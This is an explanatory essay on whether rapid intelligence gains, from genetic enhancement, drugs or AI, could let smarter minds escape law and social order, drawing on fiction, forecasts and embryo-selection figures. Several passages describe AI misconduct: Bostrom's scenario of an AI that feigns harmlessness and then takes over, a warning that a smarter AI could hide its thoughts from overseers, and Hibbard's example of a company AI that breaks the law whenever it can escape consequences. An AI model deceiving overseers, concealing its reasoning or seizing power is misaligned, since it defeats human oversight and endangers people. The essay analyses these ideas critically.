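# Could a Sudden Jump in Intelligence Break the Balance of Power Between Enhanced Minds and Ordinary Humans?

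## What is the argument that smarter minds could upset the balance of power?

Human enhancement means improving people's bodies or minds beyond a normal healthy state. Cognitive enhancement covers memory, attention and reasoning, and mild forms, such as coffee and schooling, are common. Since at least the early 1990s, some philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have worried that genetic selection, drugs, brain implants or exclusive use of powerful AI might make some people so much smarter than everyone else that police, courts and governments could no longer hold them to the rules. There is a similar worry about AI systems, and many of the same people write about both.

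Suppose $40 million disappears from a pension fund and the police suspect its finance director, who is far more intelligent than anyone ever tested. Before moving the money, she worked out which transfers the auditors sample. In the interview room, she infers from the detectives' questions which documents they have and fits her story to them. She has guessed which colleague will talk and has given him a reason to lie. Ordinary fraudsters try the same tricks, but she avoids the mistakes that eventually send them to prison.

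One such person would be a curiosity. The argument concerns a world in which many of them appear within a short time, and it runs like this:

1. Some minds become much smarter than the rest, and quickly.
2. Those minds gain large advantages in predicting people and events, in detecting and practising deception, and in solving problems.
3. Law and social order rely on nobody having advantages of that size.
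4. Law and social order therefore weaken before they can adapt.

The conclusion in the last line depends heavily on the word "quickly". If abilities rose gradually over two centuries, auditors and detectives would get smarter along with the fraudsters. The argument also needs a motive, which is missing from the four lines, since brilliant people who want to obey the law are no threat to it.

### Intelligence, IQ and "sudden"

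Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems that are hard because of the thinking they require, rather than the strength, money or time. This definition is close to the one in Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's post *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who, according to Mother Jones (2026), once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

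Some wider definitions of intelligence would settle the matter without any need for evidence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, a more intelligent fraudster is automatically better at getting away with fraud. Benson-Tilsen's definition has some of the same problem, because it includes political charisma, good judgement and empathy. He concedes, however, that in practice it will mean IQ, since a trait that is hard to measure is also hard to increase. Much of the dispute about the second premise comes from the difference between these two meanings, because a person could gain fifty points on a reasoning test and remain a poor judge of character.

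Test designers set the average IQ score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15 points. On a bell curve, about 68 percent of people score between 85 and 115, roughly one in 44 scores above 130, and roughly one in 740 scores above 145. Benson-Tilsen asks readers to imagine gains of 30 or 50 points, or two to a little over three standard deviations, which he describes as going from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considers people with scores in the 300s, more than thirteen standard deviations above average. Such scores are hard to interpret because IQ measures how someone compares with other people, and nobody is at that level to compare with.

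An enhanced mind is a person whose intelligence has been raised far above the ordinary range by genes, drugs, implants or exclusive use of powerful AI, and ordinary humans are people without such enhancement. A sudden jump is a rise in intelligence faster than laws, institutions and other people can adapt to it, so whether a rise counts as sudden depends partly on how fast they respond. Millidge estimates that genetic enhancement would take 15 to 30 years to become widely usable and that the children would need at least 20 more to grow up, which puts any large effect some 40 to 50 years away. He adds that the first births would give 10 to 20 years' warning. This rise would be sudden only if governments failed to act on that warning, but a drug or an AI system that worked on adults could take effect without the wait for children to grow up.

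### The information limit

A genius cannot predict the tosses of a fair coin any better than a schoolchild can. Both can work out the exact odds, and over a thousand tosses each will be right about five hundred times. Both have reached an information limit, which is the best performance the available evidence allows, however well someone reasons.

Chance is only one source of such ceilings. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses another, which econometricians call identification problems. These do not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose a pollster contacts 100 people, 60 answer, and 30 of those say yes. The 40 who didn't answer might all have said yes or all have said no, so the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. If the pollster contacts a million people and gets the same proportions, the range is the same.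 The range is much wider for recent American election polls, where Dominitz and Manski report that response rates are commonly below 2 percent. In medicine, no survey could fix one such problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who received treatment B would have fared on treatment A.

Only a different kind of data or an added assumption narrows the range, and stronger assumptions make the result less credible. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the dominant kind of AI will outperform humans at this.

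That limit depends on the available evidence, though, and a clever person may know what further evidence to look for. Someone who could film the thumb and measure the spin would beat chance at predicting coin tosses. Similarly, the finance director cannot deduce that a cleaner saw her through a half-open door if nothing she has perceived bears on it, but she might think to check the cleaning rota. Detectives, enhanced or not, are also limited by their evidence, so missing information can protect the guilty as well as the innocent.

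Researchers disagree about how much of practical life lies under such ceilings. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) discusses an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that many practical tasks involve uncertainty nobody can remove, so even very capable AI may not do much better than human experts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind agree in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that a superintelligence, roughly a system more capable than large organisations of people, would not be omnipotent. But they also list substantial AI achievements, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Another is the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that let users gain unauthorised powers over a computer.

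In mathematics and computer code, nearly all the relevant evidence is already on the page, so better reasoning brings its full benefit. Much less evidence is available for judging a witness's memory or predicting next year's election. The second premise may therefore be true of problem-solving but much weaker for prediction and lie detection. An enhanced person might find a gap in the tax code overnight and still predict the election no better than her neighbour.

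### Where the argument comes from

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge thought that amplifying people might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building machines from scratch. He had hoped it would also be safer, but ended up unsure. Amplification for individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". His reason was that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from scratch might be more benign. He also noted that much of that deadliness may be unnecessary today, when losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises.

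In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Bostrom and Roache write that people with radically enhanced minds could end up with "vast advantages" in earning money, planning ahead and swaying other people, and that an enhanced elite might in this way acquire socially significant power. They connect this to the geneticist Lee Silver's fear that the enhanced would band together to dominate and exploit everyone else, and might in time become a separate species. Bostrom and Roache restrict the worry to radical enhancement because they expect near-term drugs and similar methods to bring small or moderate gains at best. They also call such a two-tier society "rather far-fetched", for reasons that concern whether a gap would form at all.

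In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard writes that natural humans have roughly the same intelligence. They share the same daily skills, and a speaker of English can learn French. If a person's intelligence instead depended on how large a brain they could afford, and their wealth depended on their intelligence, each gain would pay for the next and small differences would become enormous. The most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn, which would shut most people out of social decisions even if nobody lied or broke a law.

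Benson-Tilsen comes closest to the finance director. His post collects ways in which amplification might make an AI catastrophe more likely, chiefly by helping reckless AI researchers slip past those who would restrain them. He calls one group of reasons "intrinsic regulatory escape"; regulatory escape is a state in which the regulated can act faster or more cleverly than those who regulate them. Very intelligent people, he reasons, would be unlike the people whom society has learned to raise, persuade and police, so society would do all of these things less well. It might fail:

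- to convince them that advanced AI is dangerous;
- to instil values and ethics in them;
- to give them support, such as empathy, peers and a suitable place in life;
- to understand what they are doing;
- to detect when they are mistaken, lying, deceiving or overconfident;
- to manage the logistics of punishing them for bad behaviour;
- to be, by their standards, a sane and good world that needs no urgent shaking up.

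The detectives in the pension case encounter the failures of understanding and lie detection. Several of the other failures begin much earlier, when a child grows up without intellectual equals, and better policing would not address them.

Benson-Tilsen lists these as possible harms and gives no measurements to support them. He thinks amplification would on balance reduce the danger from AI, and he wrote the post to look for the best reasons against that view. He warns that he considers many of the items untrue, misrepresented or wrongly emphasised, though some give him real pause.

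His post also gives the fullest argument for expecting order to fail before it adapts. Existing institutions have settled into a rough equilibrium with people's current abilities, and a fast change in those abilities would create conditions the institutions aren't suited to. They could also fail abruptly. He suggests that in a contest between AI researchers and regulators, there may be a soft threshold past which the researchers' ability to carry on overpowers the regulators' ability to stop them. He sees similar patterns in tax evasion and media piracy.

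Millidge adds that engineers can read the written reasoning of present AI models without disturbing it, while nobody can read a human schemer's thoughts, and a person in a brain scanner knows that she is in one. Benson-Tilsen fears that machines could conceal their thinking too, and says in Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) that a smarter AI "could hide its thoughts". The argument about AI has much the same steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, describes four speakers who reasoned that once AI surpasses human intelligence, it can model, predict and exploit weaker minds, humans can no longer control it or bargain with it, and manipulation and abuse follow.

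Writers who argue that law relies on nobody having such advantages usually point to enforcement. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture abstract, suggests another reason. People value government by rules because it helps them work around their limited memories, their favouritism and their difficulty coordinating in large numbers. Agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value the rules. The lecture is about AI, but the argument also applies to an enhanced person, who might see little point in the law even if they could easily be caught breaking it.

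### Richer, unpunished or in charge

Discussions of an enhanced elite often mix three claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that enhanced people would be richer. Bostrom and Roache cite studies in which more intelligent people earn more, so this is plausible even for modest enhancement. But rich people are still subject to taxes and criminal law, and a legal system can work despite a wide income gap.

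A stronger claim is that enhanced people could break rules without being punished. This would require skill at evasion, which someone could have without being wealthy or influential. How much it would matter depends on how many people could do it. A legal system can survive a few criminals who are never caught, as it survives unsolved murders today, provided that most people still expect to be caught if they break the law.

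The strongest claim is that enhanced people could rule. Unlike outwitting a detective once, ruling requires soldiers, officials and taxpayers to keep obeying. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart included this dependence in his premise of approximate equality, which holds that no individual can dominate others for long without cooperation. But people might cooperate willingly. Millidge expects a society with many enhanced people to let them run its intellectual and economic life, and then to depend on their decisions.

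The bioethicist Daniel Wikler describes how enhanced people could come to rule others by legal means. In a chapter quoted in Robin Hanson's blog post *Future Incompetence*, he observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but become incompetent in a city, because the majority arranges city life to suit itself. Society then takes away some of their rights to protect them. If enhanced people rearranged the world to suit their own abilities, Wikler argues, they could be within their rights to do the same to everyone else. Gentzel (2023) replies in *Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* with a classical liberal defence of the unenhanced, whom he assumes will be a minority by then. A legal order could also flourish among superior minds but exclude everyone else. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page from the companion site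 to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point about AI systems and notes that humans never respected the property rights of the dodo.

The argument assumes that some minds could become much smarter quickly. Assessing this means looking at what the published scenarios describe, what could cause a sudden jump and how large it could be. The supposed advantages of a smarter mind raise the questions of how much better it could predict people and events, whether it would detect lies or tell better ones, and what it could do with problems that defeat everyone else. On the last question, the AI systems of 2026 are the only example beyond the human range. Whether law depends on people being roughly equal in power is partly a philosophical question, but there is also relevant evidence on whether smarter offenders escape the law and whether higher intelligence leads to power over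 other people. The argument concludes that order would weaken before it could adapt. The nearest test of this is what happened to institutions when AI problem-solving improved sharply in 2026. The conclusion also depends on whether a sudden gap would bring conflict between the enhanced and everyone else, and on what could keep the balance.

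## What do the scenarios describe?

Writers usually illustrate the argument with a particular person, class or machine. Some of the best-known scenarios come from science fiction, and others are forecasts by scientists and philosophers. The scenarios differ in who becomes smarter, how quickly and by how much, and in how the damage happens.

### One person against the state

The fictional character most like the finance director is Leon Greco, the narrator of Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991). Greco nearly drowns after falling through ice, and doctors treat his brain damage with an experimental drug, hormone K, which leaves him much cleverer than before. *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*, an essay on the story, follows him through four injections. Early on, he surprises himself by recalling fourteen digits. A CIA psychologist then tests his potential as a strategist with problems such as how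 to mobilise people against a new coal-burning plant. Greco obtains more of the drug and goes on the run.

He stays free largely by predicting how investigators will interpret what he does. He plants a program in a motor vehicle department's computer that substitutes another picture whenever someone requests his photograph, then tells his pursuers about it. He expects them to attribute this to vanity and look for the mistakes a vain man would make. The CIA announces that he is an escaped, murderous mental patient, but he still evades capture.

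Greco finally loses to an equal, Reynolds, who has also taken hormone K. Reynolds announces himself by making five of Greco's stocks fall at once. The companies' initials can be rearranged to spell Greco's name. While Greco wants knowledge for its own sake, Reynolds wants to improve the world, and plans to enhance a few helpers and deal with any who become a threat. When they meet, Reynolds destroys Greco's mind with one spoken word, which works because of clues he planted beforehand. The two men could briefly check each other, but ordinary people had no part in that balance and afterwards depend on Reynolds's good intentions.

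In an interview with Gizmodo (2016), the futurist Michael Anissimov described an already powerful leader, whom he called "Maximillian", who makes himself unassailable by enhancing his own intelligence. Anissimov expects this to require brain implants with millions of electrodes, since he thinks drugs are too crude for large gains. The implants would produce "super-Einsteins", people smarter than anyone who has ever lived. They might control other people's minds, beat the stock market or design inventions that change the world almost overnight. The bare argument gives no motive, but Anissimov says enhanced people could keep a merely human morality and use their intellects for pleasure or even genocide.

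A Maximillian would have soldiers and officials from the start, whereas Greco has none. But a Maximillian would also depend on the engineers who build his implant and the surgeons who fit it, and they could do the same for a rival. Anissimov's scenario therefore works only if the leader keeps the technology to himself, at least until his lead is too large for anyone to close.

Anissimov's defence of the feats is weaker. He argues that they seem impossible to us only in the way modern science would have seemed impossible to people in the Stone Age, and that it would be strange if intelligence had a ceiling just above the human level. That is a good reason to think smarter minds are possible, but it doesn't show that any mind could control another, or that the evidence needed to beat the market exists. A participant in *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion post from an online reading group, also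 points out a problem with the Stone Age comparison. Human abilities have grown enormously over the past 20,000 years, but mostly because people accumulated knowledge and tools rather than because they became more intelligent.

### Everyone at once

In Poul Anderson's novel *Brain Wave* (1954), the Earth drifts out of a region of space that had been slowing down every brain on it. All people and animals become cleverer within a short time, so there is no enhanced elite. One review, *Celebrating Five Favourite Works of Poul Anderson* (2019), describes them as five times smarter, while another, in Fantasy Literature, has most people's IQs quadrupling to around 500.

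Order can break down without anyone outwitting the police. According to the summary in Black Gate's *Humanity Uplifted*, people with dull jobs refuse to do them, some city dwellers riot and others leave for the countryside. Two months after the change, most shops in one small town have closed. One character remarks that "basic personality does not change", and many people use their new mental energy to build elaborate justifications for their old hatreds and superstitions. Thousands flock to a man who proclaims himself the "Third Ba'al".

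The novel separates the speed of the change from the gap between people, two things the argument tends to conflate. Everyone becomes more intelligent, so no new gap opens between criminals and detectives, but the economy suffers because it had relied on millions of people being willing to do boring work. The people trying to restore order are cleverer too. A labour organiser, Felix Mandelbaum, becomes New York's chief administrator, and scientists build a shield that protects the city from a Soviet nuclear attack. By the end, the enhanced are preparing to leave the Earth to the minority whose minds remain closer to the old human level.

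This recovery may be too easy. Even a brilliant administrator needs lorry drivers, and some of them have just resigned. Andy Johnson, who presents a podcast on classic science fiction, complains that Anderson relies almost entirely on genius and neglects the complex systems and skills needed to run a society, let alone launch a starship.

### A separate class

In Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, a 1991 novella that she expanded into a novel in 1993, rich parents buy genetic changes that make their children healthier, more intelligent and able to live without sleep. There are only a few hundred of these "Sleepless" in the United States, and at first they hold no power over anyone. As Marion Deeds recounts in Fantasy Literature's *Beggars in Spain by Nancy Kress*, ordinary Americans pass laws that stop them from owning 24-hour businesses, on the grounds that they would have an unfair advantage.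 Prisoners murder a Sleepless inmate. The Sleepless retreat to their own compound and later to a space station. Nearly a century after the first Sleepless were born, their leaders, facing a 92 percent tax, declare independence and threaten American cities with a biological weapon.

For most of the novel, the law works against enhanced people, and frightened voters use it to punish them for being different. The danger to everyone else comes decades later, from a group whose members have expected persecution all their lives. Deeds wonders why nobody in the government objected to letting brilliant people who hate the country run an orbital platform. The Sleepless got that opportunity partly through official carelessness, which their intelligence does not excuse.

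Lee Silver's scenario is much slower. Prospect's *Two tiers for the future* describes the United States 300 years from now, when 10 percent of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes and the rest, the "Naturals", do not. The GenRich control the whole economy, the media and the knowledge industry. Naturals work as labourers or in low-paid services, and their state schools teach only the basic skills for such jobs. Some Natural families bought their way up in the 22nd and 23rd centuries, but hardly any still can. In the scenario, sociologists have just found that 90 percent of the few mixed couples are infertile, and the two classes are becoming separate species. In *Return of the GenRich?* (2009), Pete Shanks asks why people like to talk up the idea of new human species.

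Institutions in Silver's America have three centuries to adapt, which is ample time, but they adapt in the wrong direction. Public money for schools declines, and the classes drift further apart. The GenRich don't need to deceive a detective, because they already own the businesses and newspapers.

Hibbard's loop, in which wealth buys intelligence and intelligence earns wealth, could produce a similar division faster. Whether small differences grow depends on how much of the advantage carries over each time around the loop, and his short statement of the idea gives no figures. Suppose one family is 20 percent richer than another, that this buys its children brains 10 percent larger, and that those brains make the children 30 percent richer. At the same rates, the grandchildren will be 45 percent richer, and the lead will keep growing. But if the same brains made the children only 15 percent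 richer, the grandchildren's lead would shrink to about 11 percent. Savings and inheritance would help the rich family stay ahead, and falling prices for enhancement would help the poorer one catch up.

Chiang's story *It's 2059, and the Rich Kids are Still Winning* (2019) describes the second half of this loop failing, after a project enhances the intelligence of poor children. *The sublime science fiction of Ted Chiang* summarises the project as succeeding genetically but then running into structural poverty and economic inequality. If clever people also need connections to make money, the loop favours families that were already rich.

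Hibbard worries mainly about rich people who own superior machines. He thinks there will be political will to stop AI from taking control of humanity, but that politics will favour teaming AI with the wealthy and powerful, whom power will then corrupt. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives the example of a company named Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion that answers questions, orders food and chats. From these conversations, the company's central AI learns who is friends with whom and who influences whom. It can predict which ideas will spread and work out how to promote policies that suit the company. The chief executive, who cannot follow the AI's model of society, tells it to maximise profits, and the AI will break the law whenever it can calculate a way to avoid the consequences.

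Much of the advantage in this example comes from data. The company listens to billions of people, so its information limit is far higher than any outsider's. An enhanced person without those records might reason better than the machine but still predict people less accurately.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI systems, though people often apply its reasoning to enhanced humans. Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter to a system trying to take over the world, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises with their uses:

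- intelligence amplification, to improve its own mind;
- strategising, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition;
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control;
- hacking, to steal computers, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, to create weapons, surveillance and space transport;
- economic productivity, to earn money for the rest.

In his takeover scenario, programmers first build an AI that helps improve itself. The AI then takes over most of this work, and its intelligence rises rapidly. Next it makes a long-term plan while pretending to be harmless. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing the humans to remove opposition.

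Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Greco can fool the CIA, but he would not have a superpower in this sense unless he could out-strategise every government, army and company together. If a system had superpowers in several areas, a takeover would hardly be surprising. It is harder to know whether anything would reach that level, and a person who had gained 50 IQ points would fall far short of it.

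The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. A supercomputer might therefore be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no civilisation. Another participant in the reading group suggests that humans dominate because they are better at passing on what they learn. If so, a lone genius would gain less than Bostrom's comparison implies, because everyone else can learn from the same books.

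The seven main scenarios make quite different assumptions:

| Scenario | Who gains | How fast | How large a gain | What does the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang, "Understand" | One man, then a second | Over four injections | Beyond any ordinary human | Prediction and deception |
| Anderson, *Brain Wave* | Everyone, including animals | Almost at once | Four or five times | Workers abandon dull jobs |
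| Kress, *Beggars in Spain* | A few hundred children of the rich | One generation | Higher intelligence and no need for sleep | Hostile laws, then retaliation |
| Silver's two classes | 10 percent of Americans | 300 years | Enough to put most Naturals out of the running | Control of the economy and media |
| Anissimov's leader | One leader or a small group | Not specified | Beyond anyone who has lived | Manipulation, wealth and inventions |
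| Hibbard's loop | Whoever can pay | Faster with each turn | No stated limit | Others lose any say in decisions |
| Bostrom's AI | One AI system | An "intelligence explosion" | More than the rest of civilisation combined | Several superpowers together |

Only "Understand" closely resembles the pension fraud. Silver's GenRich and Hibbard's wealthy could come to run society without committing a crime, so better detectives would not help against them, but taxes or public funding for enhancement might.

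### What a story can establish

A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent. Greco's trick with the photograph, for example, shows how intelligence could protect a lone fugitive from an agency with thousands of staff, since he only has to know what his pursuers will infer. Working through a scenario can also reveal consequences absent from the abstract argument, such as the unfilled jobs in *Brain Wave*.

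A scenario cannot show that its events are likely, however gripping it is. Extra detail tends to make a story more convincing, but it also makes the story less probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to happen. If a scenario needs five independent events and each has a 70 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 17 percent. A low probability for one scenario doesn't refute the general argument, since a different chain of events might lead to the same result.

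Another difficulty with stories about superior minds is that ordinary people write them. As *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* observes, Greco never says anything that Chiang could not have said. He reports great discoveries in number theory, but readers never see them. Chiang could work out the photograph trick in full, so a clever ordinary fugitive could presumably think of it too. The word that destroys a mind would be superhuman, but nobody knows how to make such a word, so readers have to take it on trust.

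Some authors don't try to explain how a superior mind thinks. *Five Cautionary SF Tales About Enhanced Intelligence* (Nicoll, 2023) describes George Turner's novel *Brain Child*, in which an Australian experiment produces a group of children so advanced that ordinary people cannot usefully assess what they achieve. The children kill themselves for reasons nobody understands. Leaving their thinking unexplained is probably more honest than letting them explain their theories, but it offers no evidence about what such minds could do.

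Speed of thought is easier to portray. An author can spend a month on a decision that a character makes in a second, and can look up facts that the character remembers. Fiction can therefore give a fair picture of someone who thinks like a very able person with unlimited time, but it is much less reliable about anyone whose thoughts no human could have, even with unlimited time.

### Does one kind of intelligence bring the others?

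Most of the scenarios assume that higher general intelligence improves every skill at once. Greco gets better at mathematics and then at reading people, and he needs only two or three attempts to master physical skills that normally take thousands. Anissimov moves from better concept formation to mind control within a few sentences. The argument about law depends on something like this assumption, because a talent for puzzles alone would not get the finance director through her police interview.

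Silver is a partial exception. His GenRich scientists, athletes, musicians and business people come from separate lines of enhancement, although he includes some intellectual generalists. One of Anderson's characters also objects that IQ tests leave out skills such as finding water in a desert, and that a garage mechanic may be better at surviving than a mathematician.

The philosopher Mark Walker and the neurobiologist Mark Changizi develop this objection in Gizmodo's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?* Walker denies that intelligence in the IQ sense is "a universal instrument" for getting whatever one wants. Some people excel at physics but cannot write a decent sentence, and others understand people's motives but struggle with equations. A few are good at everything, but he sees no reason to think that enhancing one ability would enhance them all. He also worries that people with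 narrowly enhanced minds could become pig-headed or supremely self-confident, which would seriously handicap a criminal.

Changizi's explanation is that people reserve the word "intelligence" for tasks that human brains do badly. Chess and logic puzzles depend heavily on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, so they feel hard and success at them looks impressive. Knowing what to say to an upset colleague, and how to say it, draws on abilities that evolution has refined, so people do it without noticing and rarely call it intelligence. If he is right, a drug that doubled working memory might greatly improve someone's chess while barely affecting their social skills.

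The assumption does have some support. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the abilities share some causes. But we can't tell from a correlation among ordinary people what an intervention would do. Tall people tend to have big feet, but surgery to lengthen someone's legs wouldn't change their shoe size. The effect of an enhancement would depend largely on whether it acted on the shared causes or on one skill. Miles Brundage's *Superintelligence review* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who regards "intelligence" as just the name for being better at many mental tasks, in which case there may be no single thing to enhance.

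Bostrom gives an argument for the assumption, at least for machines. The blog post *Superintelligence* (2020) quotes his claim that a system that can learn has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach", because it can develop new skills as it needs them, including empathy and political acumen. He also accepts that a machine might answer intelligence-test questions with superhuman efficiency and be good at little else, so his claim is about the ability to learn, which a high test score doesn't guarantee.

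The same reasoning partly applies to people. An enhanced mind with no natural gift for persuasion could study it, as salespeople and barristers do. But an AI that can redesign itself has options that a person with a fixed brain lacks. Some skills are also slow to learn because the feedback is poor. Someone practising persuasion on colleagues, for example, may never find out which of them saw through her.

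## What could cause a sudden jump in intelligence, and how large could it be?

In Ted Chiang's story "Understand", Leon Greco becomes superhuman after four injections. As of late 2026, no drug, implant or genetic treatment has a comparable effect. Parents can already choose embryos for their predicted intelligence, but the expected gain is a few IQ points, and the children take about twenty years to grow up. Methods that might add 50 points still lack essential steps. AI has improved far faster than any of these, but it doesn't change its users' brains.

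### Drugs

A drug would be the best way to cause a sudden jump, because it would work on adults and a factory could make millions of doses. Bostrom and Roache expected only small or moderate gains from drugs, and Benson-Tilsen expects even less. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he dismisses nootropics (drugs people take to think better), brain training and good sleep as "weaksauce".

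He also gives a general reason for pessimism, known as Algernon's law. If evolution could have made some change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably would not have helped people leave more descendants. A simple chemical that made everyone smarter should therefore have a hidden drawback, or the body would already produce it.

The law has exceptions. A brain that used much more energy would have been a handicap in a famine, but it would matter little to people with enough food. Benson-Tilsen also wonders whether certain signalling molecules could restore a child's ability to learn in adults. He says he hasn't studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense, and some of the brain's connections may be lost for good after childhood. Hormone K is fictional, and it has no obvious real equivalent.

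### Choosing between embryos

In embryo selection, a couple has IVF, a laboratory reads the embryos' DNA, and the couple chooses which one to implant. To rank the embryos for intelligence, a company calculates a polygenic score for each. The score counts the genetic variants that large studies have linked to higher intelligence and gives more weight to those with stronger links. A better score explains a larger share of the variance, or spread, in people's IQs.

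The expected gain, compared with picking one of the couple's embryos at random, is:

**expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × √(share of variance explained ÷ 2) × 15**

Each embryo counts as one draw from a standard bell curve, and the best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The share of variance that the genetic score explains is halved because siblings' scores have only about half the variance found among unrelated people. Multiplying by 15 converts the result into IQ points. If the score explains 10 percent of the variance, selecting the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × √0.05 × 15, or about 5 points.

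The same formula gives these gains for other cases:

| Number of embryos | Score explains 4.3% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 3.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 5.2 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 8.4 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 10.9 points | 24.3 points |

The first column is close to the situation that Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) studied in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men and simulated the embryos that each pair might produce. Their polygenic score explained 4.3 percent of the variance in IQ. The top embryo out of ten had a predicted advantage of about 3 points over the average. With only five embryos, the usable number from a typical IVF cycle, the advantage was about 2.5 points.

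Extra embryos bring rapidly diminishing returns. Going from ten to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain by the formula above, and multiplies it by only 1.7 by the approximation Karavani and colleagues used. A better score helps more, but its accuracy cannot exceed the genetic contribution to intelligence. Even with 1,000 embryos and a score far better than any in use (the bottom right corner of the table), the gain is less than 30 points.

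These are averages, and individual children will vary widely. Karavani and colleagues give a generous example in which the score explains 15 percent of the variance, and the score and the parents' own IQs together capture all of the genetic contribution. A child selected from ten embryos would then have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95 percent range of 88 to 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. The selected child would still have about a one in four chance of being below the population average. The team's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that in real families with about ten adult children each, the child with the best genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of cases.

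Scores are also less accurate at telling siblings apart, which is what embryo selection requires. Part of a score's apparent accuracy among unrelated people comes from its correlation with their ancestry and the kind of home their parents provide, and siblings share both. According to Emily Merchant, quoted in a UC Davis magazine, a score that predicts years of education explains about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings. If an IQ score lost accuracy in the same proportion, the 5-point gain in the worked example would drop to about 3. The scores also work considerably worse for people of non-European ancestry.

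### What companies sell

Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reports that Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, launched its embryo service in June 2025 for $5,999. The traits on offer included intelligence, longevity and eye colour. In autumn 2026, the company announced a new model that projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026).

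That figure, nearly a whole standard deviation, is the gap between the best embryo and the worst. Parents who didn't select would get an average embryo. The best of ten should be about as far above the average as the worst is below it, so the company's own figure implies a gain of about 7 points. For the formula to give 7 points, the score would have to explain about 19 percent of the variance. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find...*, cites an outside analysis that puts the advantage closer to 5 points, which corresponds to about 9 percent. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical blog post, gives an upper bound of 6 points for selecting among ten embryos with this kind of score.

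The dispute is therefore about whether the gain is closer to 3 points or 7. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics should not offer such tests yet. In September 2026, the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change advertisements suggesting it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, nevertheless expects more parents to use the tests because they want the traits for their children.

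About 2 percent of American babies are born through IVF, as Komando notes. If all their parents chose embryos for intelligence, and this raised the children's IQs by an average of 5 points, the average for the whole generation would rise by a tenth of a point. The effect would be more noticeable at the top of the range, since about one person in 260 would score above 145 in a group whose average was 5 points higher, instead of one in 740. These children would be no more intelligent than the brilliant people who already exist, and those born in 2027 would turn twenty in 2047.

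### From 5 points to 50

Each new generation of parents could select again. At 5 points a generation and 25 years between generations, a gain of 50 points would take 250 years. The proposals that interest Benson-Tilsen would fit this process into one generation by doing most of the selecting in cells before any child is conceived.

He calls the goal "strong" amplification. In his later post on the risks, he imagined gains of 30 or 50 points, but the target in the overview is many people seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 500 billion would reach that level naturally, so there would probably be no such person alive today. He wants such people because he thinks making advanced AI safe requires solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in time.

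He calculates the 50 points from an existing genetic score that explains more than 12 percent of the variance in IQ. Its correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. Raising a genome's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Picking the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so his methods would have to raise it about nine times as much.

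A 50-point gain would take a child of average parents to 150, well short of his target of 205. The 50-point estimate may also be too high. The 12 percent figure could shrink among siblings, as the education score does, and a loss in the same proportion would cut the gain to about 30 points. The calculation also assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up in combinations no human has ever had. Researchers estimated those effects from ordinary people, and nobody knows whether they hold at ten standard deviations.

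Benson-Tilsen's overview divides the work into four steps:

1. Know which genome would produce a very intelligent person. He considers this solved well enough.
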